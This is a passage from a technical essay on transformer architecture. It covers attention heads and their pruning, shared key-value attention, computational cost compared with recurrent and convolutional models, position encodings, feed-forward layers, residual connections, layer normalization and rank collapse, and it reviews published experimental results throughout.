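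In *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019), Shazeer ran a related test on a larger English-German model. With eight heads and 128-entry keys, the model scored 26.7 BLEU on the development set. He then cut the total key size of all heads to 128 and widened the feed-forward layers to keep the number of parameters constant. The model scored 25.8 with one head of 128, 26.2 with two heads of 64, 26.1 with four of 32, and 25.8 with eight of 16. On a language modeling benchmark, the same four divisions had perplexities between 30.9 and 31.2, against 29.9 for the model with full-size heads. In both tests, the total size of the heads mattered more than how he divided it.

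### Pruning heads after training

Two 2019 studies removed heads from trained transformers. Michel and colleagues used the big transformer for English-French translation, which has 16 heads in each attention layer, and replaced the output of one head at a time with zeros. Removing a head made a statistically significant difference to the BLEU score for only eight of the 96 encoder heads, and in four of those eight cases the score went up.

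Michel et al. (2019) reduced one layer at a time to its single best head. In most layers this barely changed the score, but in the cross-attention of the last decoder layer it lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU. When they removed heads from the whole model, starting with those estimated to be least important, they could remove about 20% before quality noticeably fell. In BERT, a 2018 transformer that has only an encoder, they could remove about 40%. They did not retrain the models after pruning, so the remaining heads could not adapt.

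In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) took a trained English-Russian model and multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. They then continued training with a penalty on open gates, so the heads could adapt. Almost every gate ended up fully open or fully closed. Removing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered the score by only 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, four encoder heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model.

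The heads that remained longest had recognizable functions. Some attended to the next or previous word, and others followed grammatical relations. In one model, the best head for linking a verb to its object put its largest weight on the object 78% of the time, while always guessing the most common distance between them was right 41% of the time. This fits the 2017 argument that different heads can track different relations, but suggests that the encoder needs far fewer than 48 heads to do so.

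It is tempting to conclude that most heads contributed nothing. However, Voita and colleagues also trained models from scratch with exactly the heads that had survived pruning. The full model has 144 heads across its three kinds of attention and scored 29.6 BLEU:

| Heads left | Pruned after training | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
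| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

The small models did better when they started out large. This may be because heads begin with random parameters, so a model with more heads is more likely to have some that start close to a useful pattern. Training can then strengthen those heads, and the others become dispensable only after that. Michel and colleagues pruned a smaller model at different stages of training and found that most heads were about equally important in the first two epochs (passes through the data). From the tenth epoch on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85 to 90% of the BLEU score.

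The evidence for this explanation is moderate at best. The two columns differ by at most half a BLEU point, and the pruned models also benefited from extra training that started from an already trained model.

Recent work also finds redundancy. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified mathematical model in which about one head per hidden feature is enough after training. In *ProxyAttn* (2025), a single head could replace all 32 heads of a Llama model when estimating which parts of a long text matter, while a Qwen model needed about four. This substitution only helps to select the text, and the model still uses all its heads to process it.

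### Sharing keys and values between heads

The main later change to heads was made to speed up text generation. Generating each token requires the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. The model stores these in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them, but it still has to load the whole cache from memory for each new token. For long texts, this loading takes more time than the arithmetic.

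Shazeer, who had proposed multiple heads, also proposed multi-query attention, in which each head keeps its own queries but all heads share one set of keys and values. With eight heads, this makes the cache eight times smaller. In his translation model, it cut the decoder's time per token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, while the development score fell from 26.7 to 26.5 BLEU. Perplexity on the language modeling benchmark rose from 29.9 to 30.2.

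His results also suggest that most of the benefit of multiple heads comes from having several queries, each with a separate output projection. The model with a single 128-entry head scored 25.8. Multi-query attention also has only one 128-entry key and value per position, but it has eight queries, and it recovered 0.7 of the 0.9 points separating the single-head model from the full model. All three models had the same number of parameters. Separate keys and values added little, so the lack of separate value projections in Lin and colleagues' model may have been less of a handicap than its fixed queries.

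Grouped-query attention is a compromise in which each group of heads shares one set of keys and values. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, converted a trained multi-head model, T5-XXL, by averaging the key and value projections within each group and then training for another 5% of the original steps. These were the average scores on summarization, translation and question answering:

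| Attention | Average score | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 47.2 | 1.51 |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 47.1 | 0.28 |
| Multi-query | 46.6 | 0.24 |

Multi-query attention also made training unstable. When Ainslie and colleagues trained smaller models with it from scratch, the loss often spiked, and the models failed completely when fine-tuned on tasks with long inputs. The converted grouped-query models appeared to be stable.

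Conversion can reduce accuracy much more when the model gets less retraining. *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them* (2024) reduced a model with 1.3 billion parameters to eight sets of keys and values, and its average accuracy fell from 71.4% to 65.0%. Aligning similar heads before merging them kept accuracy at 68.5%. Heads that were trained separately store information in different ways, so merging them can reduce accuracy more than training with shared keys and values from the start.

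Sharing keys between heads saves memory but does not reduce the number of comparisons. *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (2026) points out that every query head still has to score every earlier position.

Latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek uses in its models, compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short vector c per token. Each head has a learned matrix U that rebuilds its key from c. The model can skip the rebuilding when it generates text, because

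q · (U c) = (Uᵀ q) · c

so it can transform the query once and compare it directly with the stored vectors. In this form, latent attention works like multi-query attention with c as the shared key. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company's preceding model used the multi-head form for training and for reading the prompt, and the multi-query form for writing the answer.

*Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of latent attention that stores 4.5 head widths per token, including half a width for position information. With 32 heads, ordinary multi-head attention would store 64 head widths, and grouped-query attention with eight groups would store 16. In the paper's experiments with models of 2.9 billion parameters, latent attention had a perplexity of 13.73 and an average accuracy of 58.75% on common-sense questions, compared with 14.14 and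 57.89% for grouped-query attention. Liu and colleagues proposed a third design, so they had no obvious reason to favor either of these two.

How much sharing keys and values lowers quality also depends on how the model uses the freed parameters. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) kept the number of attention parameters fixed, so a model with fewer key and value heads had more query heads. The training loss was "highly fluctuating" as the degree of sharing changed, and the pattern varied with model size. The paper found no general rule and chose the degree of sharing for each model by trial. In these experiments, having fewer key and value heads but more query heads did not consistently lower quality.

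## Removing recurrence and adding position signals

All the attention mechanisms described so far can work inside or on top of a recurrent network, and many of the early ones did. The transformer differed from GNMT mainly in dropping recurrence. This allowed the model to train on all positions of a sentence at once and connect any two words in one operation. Recurrence had also kept track of word order, so the transformer needed a separate position signal.

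### The complexity table

In training, six self-attention layers take six sequential steps, however long the sentence is. Six LSTM layers need at least 55 for a sentence of 50 tokens, even if each layer starts as soon as the layer below produces its first output. Self-attention also shortens the path between words. In the earlier example, "bank" and "river" are four updates apart in an LSTM and one step apart in self-attention.

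Vaswani and colleagues compared types of layers by their number of operations, the number of steps that must run in sequence, and the longest path between two positions. Their table gives growth rates, where n is the number of tokens, d the width of the vectors, k the window of a convolution, and r the neighborhood in a restricted form of self-attention that they left for future work. With n = 50, d = 512, k = 3 and r = 10, the growth rates give roughly these figures:

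| Layer | Operations | For 50 tokens | Sequential steps | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n² · d | 1.3 million | 1 | 1 |
| Recurrent | n · d² | 13.1 million | 50 | 50 |
| Convolutional | k · n · d² | 39.3 million | 1 | about 4 (log_k n) |
| Restricted self-attention | r · n · d | 0.3 million | 1 | about 5 (n/r) |

Self-attention compares each of a sentence's n tokens with all n tokens, and each comparison takes d multiplications, where d is the number of entries in a token's vector. A recurrent layer multiplies each of the n vectors by a d × d matrix. Self-attention therefore needs fewer multiplications when n is smaller than d, by a factor of d/n, which is about ten here.

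### Adding the projections

The table leaves out most of the arithmetic in a self-attention layer. The layer also multiplies every vector by the query, key, value and output matrices, which takes 4 × 13.1 = 52.4 million multiplications for 50 tokens. It performs the n² · d operations twice, once for the scores and once for the weighted averages, which adds 2.6 million.

The recurrent row is also too low for an LSTM, because it counts one matrix product per token and an LSTM has eight. Its three gates and its candidate content each multiply the current input by one matrix and the previous output by another. The corrected figures are:

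| Layer | Matrix products per token | Multiplications for 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RNN | 2 | 26.2 million |
| Self-attention with its projections | 4 | 55.0 million |
| LSTM | 8 | 104.9 million |
| Self-attention plus feed-forward layer | equivalent to 12 | 159.8 million |

The tenfold saving shrinks to a factor of 1.9 compared with an LSTM, and self-attention needs about twice as many multiplications as a plain RNN. Including the feed-forward layer that follows self-attention in every transformer layer brings the total to about 1.5 times that of an LSTM layer of the same width. Whether to include it is debatable, since an LSTM's gates also do some processing at each position. Either way, savings in computation per layer can explain little of why the transformer took less computation to train.

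The projections also change the length at which self-attention stops needing fewer multiplications than an LSTM. Setting 4nd² + 2n²d equal to 8nd² gives n = 2d, or 1,024 tokens, whereas the 2017 table implies 512. Beyond 1,024 tokens, the n² term accounts for most of self-attention's multiplications. At 10,000 tokens and the same width, self-attention needs more than five times as many multiplications as an LSTM.

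The reduction from 50 sequential steps to one is a sounder claim, although half of an LSTM's matrix products use only the current input, and a good implementation can compute these for all positions in advance. Only the four products that use the previous output must be computed one position at a time.

### How much parallel training is worth

Uszkoreit wrote that the transformer sped up training "by up to an order of magnitude", but this compares whole systems that differed in many ways. *Quasi-Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Bradbury, Merity and colleagues (2016), allows a cleaner estimate. The quasi-recurrent network (QRNN) keeps the LSTM's memory cell but computes the gates and the candidate content z from the input alone, usually from the current token and the one before it. In its simpler form, the only step that has to run in order is

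c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + (1 − f_t) ⊙ z_t

This step multiplies vectors entry by entry and involves no matrices, so it takes very little time. Bradbury and colleagues measured how many times faster a QRNN layer with 320 units ran than an optimized LSTM layer of the same size:

| Sequences processed together | 32 tokens long | 128 tokens long | 512 tokens long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.5 | 11.0 | 16.9 |
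| 64 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 256 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

These figures are for running the layer without training it, but the reported results for training were similar. The advantage almost vanishes with large batches, because a GPU can also fill its capacity by processing the same step of many sentences at once. Some of the remaining 1.3-fold speedup may come from less arithmetic, since a QRNN layer that looks at two tokens needs six matrix products and an LSTM layer needs eight.

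Each of the transformer's training batches held about 25,000 source tokens split across eight GPUs, or roughly 60 sentences of 50 tokens per GPU. At that batch size, the measurements suggest that removing the wait between steps made training about three times faster. This is a rough estimate because the transformer's layers were wider and its GPUs newer than those measured. The gain should be larger for long texts, since limited memory forces smaller batches.

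The QRNN was also slightly better than an LSTM on the tasks tested. On the Penn Treebank it reached a perplexity of 78.3, against 82.0 for the LSTM. When translating German talks into English one character at a time, it scored 19.41 BLEU against 16.53, and a pass through the training data took 1.0 hours instead of 4.2. The two models used different regularization, so the BLEU gap may not be due to the architecture alone. But the results show that in 2016 a model could already get most of the speed without giving up recurrence, and some modern recurrent models build on the same idea.

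### Convolutional models that came first

Vaswani and colleagues named three earlier models that were also designed to reduce sequential computation: the Extended Neural GPU, ByteNet and ConvS2S. All three use convolutions.

*Can Active Memory Replace Attention?* (Kaiser and Bengio, 2016) introduced the Extended Neural GPU. (Łukasz Kaiser later co-authored the transformer paper.) The model stores vectors for every word and updates them all at once with a gated convolution, but it repeats this update n times for a sentence of n tokens, and then once more for every output word. The number of sequential steps therefore still grows with sentence length, and the ByteNet paper classed the model as a convolutional RNN. On English-French translation it scored 29.6 BLEU, against 26.4 for a recurrent model with attention and slightly more parameters, but it was slower, taking about 1.7 seconds per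 step instead of 1.2.

The same experiments showed that a translation model needs each output word to depend on all the earlier ones. Versions that chose each word independently, or based only on the previous output word, scored below 5 BLEU, while the version that used all earlier output words scored 29.6. The transformer keeps this dependence and still trains in parallel.

*Neural Machine Translation in Linear Time* (Kalchbrenner, Espeholt and colleagues, 2016) introduced ByteNet, which removed recurrence along the sentence. ByteNet reads characters through a fixed stack of convolutions. Each convolution looks at spaced-out positions, and the spacing doubles from layer to layer up to a limit. With a window of three and spacings of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, five layers can reach back 62 positions. Kalchbrenner and colleagues said that a translation model should run in time proportional to sentence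 length, work on all positions in parallel, and have short paths between tokens. The transformer paper's three criteria are very similar, although self-attention does not meet the first goal because its computation grows with the square of sentence length. ByteNet had no attention and scored 23.75 BLEU on English-German, above a character-level GNMT (22.62) but below the standard GNMT.

*Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, 2017) introduced ConvS2S a month before the transformer was published. ConvS2S trains on all positions in parallel and has residual connections and learned position vectors. It also set a precedent for the transformer's cross-attention by using dot-product attention from every decoder layer to the encoder. A test model scored 21.63 BLEU with attention in all five decoder layers and 21.26 with attention only in the first.

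By May 2017, ConvS2S, a translation model without recurrence, had already beaten GNMT by about half a BLEU point. The transformer's new step was replacing the convolutions with self-attention. The base transformer scored 2.1 points more than ConvS2S with about a third of the estimated compute, but the two models also differed in many other ways. Later experiments, covered below, swap self-attention, convolution and recurrence while keeping the rest of the model fixed.

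Self-attention also shortened the paths between distant words. ConvS2S used windows without gaps, so its path length grows in proportion to the distance between words. The logarithmic path length in the 2017 paper's table applies only to models that use windows with gaps, like ByteNet. With a window of three, a network can combine information from the first and last of 50 tokens only after 25 layers. The English-German ConvS2S had 15 layers in each half, two of which did not combine information from neighboring words.

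### Do shorter paths help?

Gehring et al. and Vaswani et al. both argued that shorter paths make long-range dependencies easier to learn, but neither paper tested this directly. Tang, Müller et al. tested it in *Why Self-Attention?* (2018). They trained recurrent, convolutional and transformer models with the same software on 5.9 million English-German sentence pairs and gave them two tests.

In both tests, the model receives a source sentence with a correct translation and one or more altered versions, each containing one deliberate error. It passes if it assigns the correct translation the highest probability. The first test, from English to German, changes a verb from singular to plural or the reverse, so it no longer agrees with its subject. The full set has 35,105 cases, and the accuracies below are for those where the subject and verb are more than ten words apart. The second test,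 from German to English, has about 7,200 cases. It replaces the translation of an ambiguous noun, such as *Schlange*, which can mean a snake or a line of people, with one of the noun's other meanings.

After publication, Tang and colleagues repeated the tests with more closely matched models. All of these had six layers in each half, and the recurrent and convolutional versions received other transformer parts, such as multiple heads and feed-forward layers. The accuracies were:

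| Model | Agreement, original | Agreement, matched | Word meaning, original | Word meaning, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 95.1% | 96.9% | 84.0% | 88.1% |
| Convolutional | 84.9% | 85.0% | 82.3% | 87.2% |
| Transformer | 97.1% | 96.6% | 90.3% | 89.1% |

The agreement results don't support the short-path argument. The matched recurrent model did as well as the transformer, despite having much longer paths. In the original round, a stronger recurrent model reached 96.3% and equaled or beat the transformer when the subject and verb were 13 or more words apart. The convolutional model has shorter paths than the recurrent one but did far worse, partly because its decoder's window covered only about 16 tokens. Widening the window raised accuracy to 91.3% but lowered BLEU from 23.9 to 23.3. The convolutional model was also worse than the recurrent one when the subject was within the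 window.

A direct connection also helps only if the model learns to use it. In experiments with about 135,000 sentence pairs and much smaller models, the transformer's accuracy on long-distance agreement was 71.9% with two heads, 73.8% with four and 75.3% with eight. A recurrent model reached 77.7%, even though its BLEU score was slightly lower. A transformer with few heads may give so much attention to nearby words that little is left for distant ones.

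The transformer's lead over the recurrent model on word meanings shrank from 6.3 percentage points to 1.0 when the models were matched. The recurrent model improved by 4.1 points, while the matched transformer was 1.2 points worse than the original. From German to French, the lead shrank from 4.5 points to 0.9. So most of the original advantage seems to have come from parts other than self-attention, though a small lead remained in both language pairs.

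An important limitation of these tests is that all three models have cross-attention. When the recurrent decoder chooses a German verb, it can look up the English subject in one step, so the long path through the German sentence matters less than the argument assumes. Path length could still matter in language models, which have no source sentence, and in texts with thousands of tokens. But short paths were probably not the main reason for the transformer's lead in translating single sentences.

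### Why position signals became necessary

A recurrent network gets word order from reading the words in sequence. Self-attention doesn't, because each output is a weighted sum, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. At every layer, an encoder without a position signal would compute the same vector for "dog" in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog".

The transformer therefore adds a vector to each word's embedding before the first layer. For position pos, the entries of this vector are

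PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/d))
PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/d))

The 512 entries form 256 pairs, and each pair works like a clock hand turning at its own speed. The fastest hand completes a turn in about six tokens and the slowest in more than 60,000. Together, the pairs give each position a distinct pattern.

Vaswani and colleagues chose this formula because of how it handles relative positions. Write ω for the speed of one pair. The angle-addition rules give

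sin ω(p + k) = cos ωk · sin ωp + sin ωk · cos ωp
cos ω(p + k) = cos ωk · cos ωp − sin ωk · sin ωp

The multipliers cos ωk and sin ωk depend on the offset k but not on the position p. For a given k, the same matrix therefore turns the signal for any position into the signal for the position k places later. The dot product of the signals for two positions k places apart is the sum of cos ωk over all the sine-cosine pairs, which is largest when k is zero. If a head's query projection shifts the signal back by three places, the position part of the score will peak three tokens before the query token, wherever that token is in the sentence.

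This shows that attending by relative position is possible, but not that the model learns to do it. The model also adds the position vector to the word's embedding, so each attention score includes terms that combine words with positions. The 2017 paper presents the advantage as a hypothesis.

Earlier models had used both fixed and learned position signals. The memory network of Sukhbaatar and colleagues multiplied each word's vector by fixed weights that depended on its place in the sentence, and added learned vectors for the order of the sentences. On a type of question where word order matters, the fixed weights cut the error from 32.0% to 3.8%. ConvS2S added a learned vector for each position to the word's embedding. The transformer used the same method, with sines and cosines in place of the learned vectors.

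Vaswani and colleagues also tried learned position vectors, which scored 25.7 BLEU on the development set, compared with 25.8 for the sinusoids. Perplexity was 4.92 for both. They kept the sinusoids because these might work on sentences longer than any in the training data, but they reported no test of this. The sinusoidal formula was new to translation models, but it had no clear benefit over learned vectors in these results.

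### How much the position signal matters

The 2017 ablations never removed the position signal entirely. Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani (2018), in *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations*, did so while testing a replacement for it. Their replacement marks the distance between two words inside the attention score:

e_ij = (x_i W_Q) · (x_j W_K + a_{j−i}) / √d_k

Here a_{j−i} is a learned vector for the distance from word i to word j. In each direction, all distances beyond a limit share one vector. A similar learned vector can be added to the values, but leaving it out made no difference. Parikh and colleagues used a simpler distance term in 2016, with a single number per distance.

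With no position information, the base model scored 12.5 BLEU on the English-German development set, compared with 25.8 for the full version. This 13-point drop is far larger than any in the 2017 ablation table. ConvS2S lost only 0.5 points when Gehring and colleagues removed its position vectors, because a convolution already distinguishes the places within its window. The transformer's drop measures how much it depends on position information. It does not measure an advantage over GNMT, which gets the same information from its recurrence.

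Very little position information is enough to recover most of the loss. With the limit set to one, the position signals indicate only whether a word is to the left of the current word, to its right, or the current word itself, and the model scored 25.5. With a limit of two it scored 25.8, and limits up to 256 brought no further improvement. Stacked layers can probably derive finer distances from these simple signals.

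Relative positions also did somewhat better than sinusoids on the test sets:

| Model | English-German, sinusoids | English-German, relative | English-French, sinusoids | English-French, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 26.5 | 26.8 | 38.2 | 38.7 |
| Big | 27.9 | 29.2 | 41.2 | 41.5 |

Three of the four gains are half a point or less and could be due to chance. The 1.3-point gain for the big English-German model is less likely to be. Using both kinds of signal together brought no further benefit. The relative version slowed training steps by only about 7%. Shaw and colleagues published it within a year, which suggests that the 2017 position signal was good enough for the transformer to succeed but not the best available.

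### Rotary embeddings and models without position signals

Most recent large language models use rotary embeddings, which Su and colleagues introduced in *RoFormer* (2021). These build the relative-offset property of the sinusoids directly into the attention score. Instead of adding a vector to the embedding, each attention layer splits the query and key into pairs of entries and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If R_m is the rotation for position m, the score between a query at position m and a key at position n is

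(R_m q) · (R_n k) = q · (R_{n−m} k)

The two rotations partly cancel, so position affects the score only through the distance n − m. The model no longer has to learn relative position from vectors that mix word and position information, and the method adds no parameters. The values are not rotated.

A decoder can also do without any explicit position signal. Haviv and colleagues (2022) found in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* that language models trained without one performed almost as well as standard ones. This works because the mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose a head spreads its weight evenly, and the first token has a value of 1 while all others have 0. The output is then 0.1 at position 10 and 0.02 at position 50, so later layers can tell the positions apart. An encoder has no such mask,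 and models that read in both directions did poorly without position signals. This fits the 13-point loss that Shaw and colleagues found in a model with an encoder.

Kazemnejad and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, trained small decoders on tasks such as copying and addition and then tested them on longer inputs. The decoders without position signals did better overall than those with rotary embeddings or several other schemes. The models were small and the tasks artificial, so the results are only weak evidence about large language models.

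Some developers have since combined the two approaches. Meta's Llama 4 models, released in 2025, leave rotary embeddings out of some attention layers, and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, from the same year, leaves them out of every fourth layer. Both changes are meant to help the models handle long texts better. Kimi Linear, a 2025 hybrid from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has no position signals in its full attention layers and relies on its recurrent layers to keep track of order.

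## Feed-forward layers, residual connections and layer normalization

Self-attention moves information between positions, but most of the weights in an encoder layer belong to the feed-forward layer. Residual connections have no weights and layer normalization has very few, and both matter mainly because they make a deep stack of layers trainable. All of these parts existed before 2017. The transformer depends on them heavily, but that alone doesn't make them the reason it beat GNMT.

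### One encoder layer in formulas

The feed-forward layer applies the same two matrices to the vector x at every position:

FFN(x) = max(0, x W_1 + b_1) W_2 + b_2

In the base model, W_1 expands the vector from 512 entries to 2,048. The function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, sets negative entries to zero, and W_2 reduces the result back to 512 entries. Without the ReLU, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, and the layer could only compute weighted sums of its inputs.

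Self-attention has no comparable step for the content it moves, because once it has computed its weights, its output is a weighted sum of linear projections. In the earlier example, by contrast, one of the feed-forward layer's 2,048 inner entries could be positive only when a vector contains both "bank" and information about a river, and W_2 could then add a feature that favors *rive*.

Layer normalization rescales a vector v:

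LayerNorm(v) = γ ⊙ (v − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of v, and γ and β are learned vectors whose entries start at one and zero, respectively. At those starting values, (1, 3, 5, 7) and (10, 30, 50, 70) both become about (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34).

With residual connections, a complete encoder layer is

a = LayerNorm(x + SelfAttention(x))
y = LayerNorm(a + FFN(a))

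A decoder layer has a third line of the same form for cross-attention, between these two. The weights of a base encoder layer are distributed as follows:

| Part | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention matrices | 4 × 512 × 512 | 1,048,576 |
| Feed-forward matrices | 2 × 512 × 2,048 | 2,097,152 |
| Feed-forward biases | 2,048 + 512 | 2,560 |
| Two layer normalizations | 2 × 2 × 512 | 2,048 |
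| Residual connections | none | 0 |

The feed-forward layer has two thirds of the weights in an encoder layer and half of those in a decoder layer, which has two attention layers instead of one. Across the base model, the feed-forward layers have about 25 million weights, the attention layers about 19 million, and the token embeddings about 19 million.

### Where these parts came from

*Network In Network* (2013), a paper on image recognition, applied a small multi-layer network separately at each position of an image. It pointed out that this is equivalent to convolution with a window of size 1. Vaswani and colleagues likewise described their feed-forward layer as two convolutions with a window of size 1.

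Residual connections also come from image recognition. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) used the form y = F(x) + x because adding layers to a plain network could make it worse, even on its training data. Residual connections help partly by keeping gradients from vanishing. In a simplified example, each layer handles a single number instead of a vector, and every F has a derivative of 0.1. The error signal then shrinks by a factor of a trillion on its way back through 12 plain layers. With residual connections, each layer's derivative is 1.1, so the signal roughly triples.

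GNMT had eight LSTM layers in its encoder and eight in its decoder, and it already used residual connections between them. Wu and colleagues reported that plain stacks of LSTM layers worked well up to four layers, barely with six, and very poorly beyond eight. Residual connections can therefore explain little of the transformer's lead over GNMT, even if the transformer would perform much worse without them.

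*Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) adapted batch normalization, an earlier method that computes means and variances across a batch of training examples. Batch normalization makes the result for one example depend on the others in the batch, and it was unclear how to apply it to recurrent networks. Ba and colleagues instead computed the statistics within a single example and found that this could substantially shorten the training of recurrent networks.

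The closest precedent for combining all three is ByteNet, a convolutional translation model from 2016. Each of its layers combined a convolution along the sentence with width-1 convolutions, ReLUs, layer normalization and a residual connection. Kalchbrenner and colleagues chose layer normalization partly because batch statistics would have included later words of the translation, which the decoder must not use.

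The transformer used self-attention instead of ByteNet's convolution along the sentence, and it made the inner part of the block wider. ByteNet's inner vectors were half as wide as the vectors passed between blocks, whereas those in the transformer's feed-forward layer are four times as wide. The transformer also gave the feed-forward layer its own residual connection.

Earlier work had also separated mixing positions from processing each position. Separable convolutions, which Vaswani and colleagues cite, first combine neighboring positions separately for each vector entry, then combine the entries at each position. "Attention Is All You Need" notes that a separable convolution with a window as long as the sentence has the same complexity as self-attention plus a feed-forward layer. Parikh and colleagues had also followed attention with a feed-forward network in 2016, but only once. The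 new part seems to have been repeating self-attention and a widened feed-forward layer many times, each with its own residual connection.

### What the width experiments measure

The 2017 ablations varied the inner width of the feed-forward layers:

| Inner width | Perplexity | BLEU | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 5.12 | 25.4 | 53 million |
| 2,048 (base) | 4.92 | 25.8 | 65 million |
| 4,096 | 4.75 | 26.2 | 90 million |

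Each doubling of the feed-forward width added 0.4 BLEU and improved perplexity, so the trend is probably real. Widening these layers also looks like a fairly efficient use of parameters, because doubling the width of all the vectors in the model instead added 103 million parameters and only 0.2 BLEU. Wider vectors did lower perplexity further, to 4.66.

This table doesn't show how much the feed-forward layer as a whole contributes, because even the narrowest version has 1,024 inner entries and a ReLU. Removing the layer would take out the nonlinear step along with the parameters. Extrapolating to a width of zero isn't reliable either. A straight line through the first two rows reaches 25.0 BLEU, which would put the layer's contribution at only 0.8 points. The three rows better fit a pattern in which each halving of the width lowers the score by 0.4 points, and under that pattern the loss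 grows without limit as the width approaches zero.

An appendix to the 2017 paper comes a little closer to testing the layer itself. Leaving out the biases, the feed-forward formula can be written as

FFN(x) = Σ_i max(0, x · k_i) v_i

where k_i is a column of W_1 and v_i is a row of W_2. This resembles attention with learned, fixed keys and values, and with a ReLU in place of the softmax. Vaswani and colleagues therefore replaced every feed-forward layer with multi-head attention over learned keys and values, keeping the number of parameters the same. A version with eight heads and 1,536 key-value pairs per head scored 25.5 BLEU. A version with 16 heads and 512 pairs per head scored 25.9, slightly above the base model's 25.8.

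Both versions took about 16 hours to train instead of 12. The exact form of the feed-forward layer therefore seems to matter little for quality, and its main advantage over this alternative was speed. But this swap doesn't show what the model would lose if the layer were simply removed. Later researchers added feed-forward layers to recurrent translators, which gives better evidence of the layers' value.

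### Why attention alone collapses

There is also a theoretical reason to think that self-attention layers are not enough on their own. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved that in a network built only from self-attention, without residual connections or feed-forward layers, the vectors at all positions approach the same vector as the number of layers grows, under certain conditions. This is usually called rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all identical has a rank of at most one.

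The vectors at different positions become more alike because attention's output at each position is a weighted average of the values at all positions, and averaging tends to bring vectors closer together. Similar vectors also produce similar queries, so every position then uses nearly the same weights, which makes the next layer's averages even more alike.

Let r measure how far the position vectors are from being identical. For one layer with one head, the result is

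r_new ≤ (4β / √d_k) · r³

where β is an upper limit on the product of the sizes of the query-key and value matrices. The cube has a simple origin. A score multiplies a query by a key, so the differences in the weights are proportional to r². The weights then multiply values that themselves differ by about r.

Repeated cubing shrinks the bound very quickly. If the factor in front is 1 and r starts at 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, about 0.002 after two and about 0.000000007 after three. If averaging only halved the differences in each layer, r would still be about 0.06 after three layers.

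However, the theorem applies only if the differences start small and 4βH is less than √d_k, where H is the number of heads. The base transformer has eight heads and 64-entry keys, so β must be below 0.25, but a rough calculation puts it in the tens for the usual random starting weights. The theorem therefore doesn't cover real transformers, and the evidence that they would collapse comes from experiments.

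Dong and colleagues ran Wikipedia excerpts through three transformers, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet. When they removed the residual connections, the vectors at different positions quickly became almost identical in all three models, both before and after training. This is fairly strong evidence that the existing models depend on residual connections, but weaker evidence about what a model could learn without them, because nobody retrained these models after the change.

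Dong and colleagues proved less about the remedies than about the problem. For residual connections, they proved only that infinitely many weight settings avoid collapse. In their simplest example, all the value matrices are zero, so the attention layers do nothing. Feed-forward layers add a factor to the bound on r that reflects how strongly they can stretch differences. This looser upper bound allows a slower collapse but does not prove that the collapse is slower.

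The experiments on feed-forward layers also gave conflicting results. In the three large models, the layers had no visible effect once the residual connections were removed. Dong and colleagues expected the layers to help after retraining, since removing the residual connections had given them inputs unlike those in training. In a toy task, where a small model had to trace two arcs of a circle, adding either feed-forward layers or residual connections stopped the collapse or greatly slowed it.

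Residual connections also create many routes through the network, because information can pass through or bypass the attention in each layer. Dong and colleagues trained small models on three artificial tasks and tested routes of different lengths separately. Routes through a single attention layer were more than 80% accurate at memorizing labels, 60% at sorting letters and 65% at finding the outer points of a set. Long routes did little better than guessing. They concluded that the transformer behaves like a collection of shallow networks, though models this small may not be representative.

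Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues showed in *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022) that collapse at the start of training makes the gradients of the queries and keys vanish, which stops the attention layers from learning to undo the collapse. They also found that residual connections alone may not prevent it in deep models, but that scaling down each layer's contribution as depth increases can.

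Dong and colleagues (2021) wrote that layer normalization "plays no role", because multiplying by a matrix cannot raise the rank. Of the claims in their paper, this one has held up least well. Their argument is about exact rank, but the question is how quickly small differences disappear, which rescaling can affect. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* that attention with layer normalization still collapses for some value matrices but need not collapse for others.

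### What feed-forward layers store

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva and colleagues treated each feed-forward layer as a memory with fixed keys and values and studied what it contains. They hypothesized that each key detects a pattern in the text so far, and that the matching value represents the tokens likely to come next.

In a language model with 16 layers, human readers could usually name something in common among the training passages that most strongly activated an individual key. Keys in the lower layers tended to respond to surface patterns, such as a particular last word, and those in the upper layers to topics. The evidence for the values was weaker. Even in the upper layers, a value's most likely token matched the actual next word of the passage that most strongly activated its key only about 3.5% of the time. That is far above chance, but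 it suggests that the prediction usually comes from many values together.

Researchers have since used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal vectors into more interpretable features. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that the features in the feed-forward layers themselves are nearly as interpretable. If this is right, much of the interpretable structure was already present in those layers.

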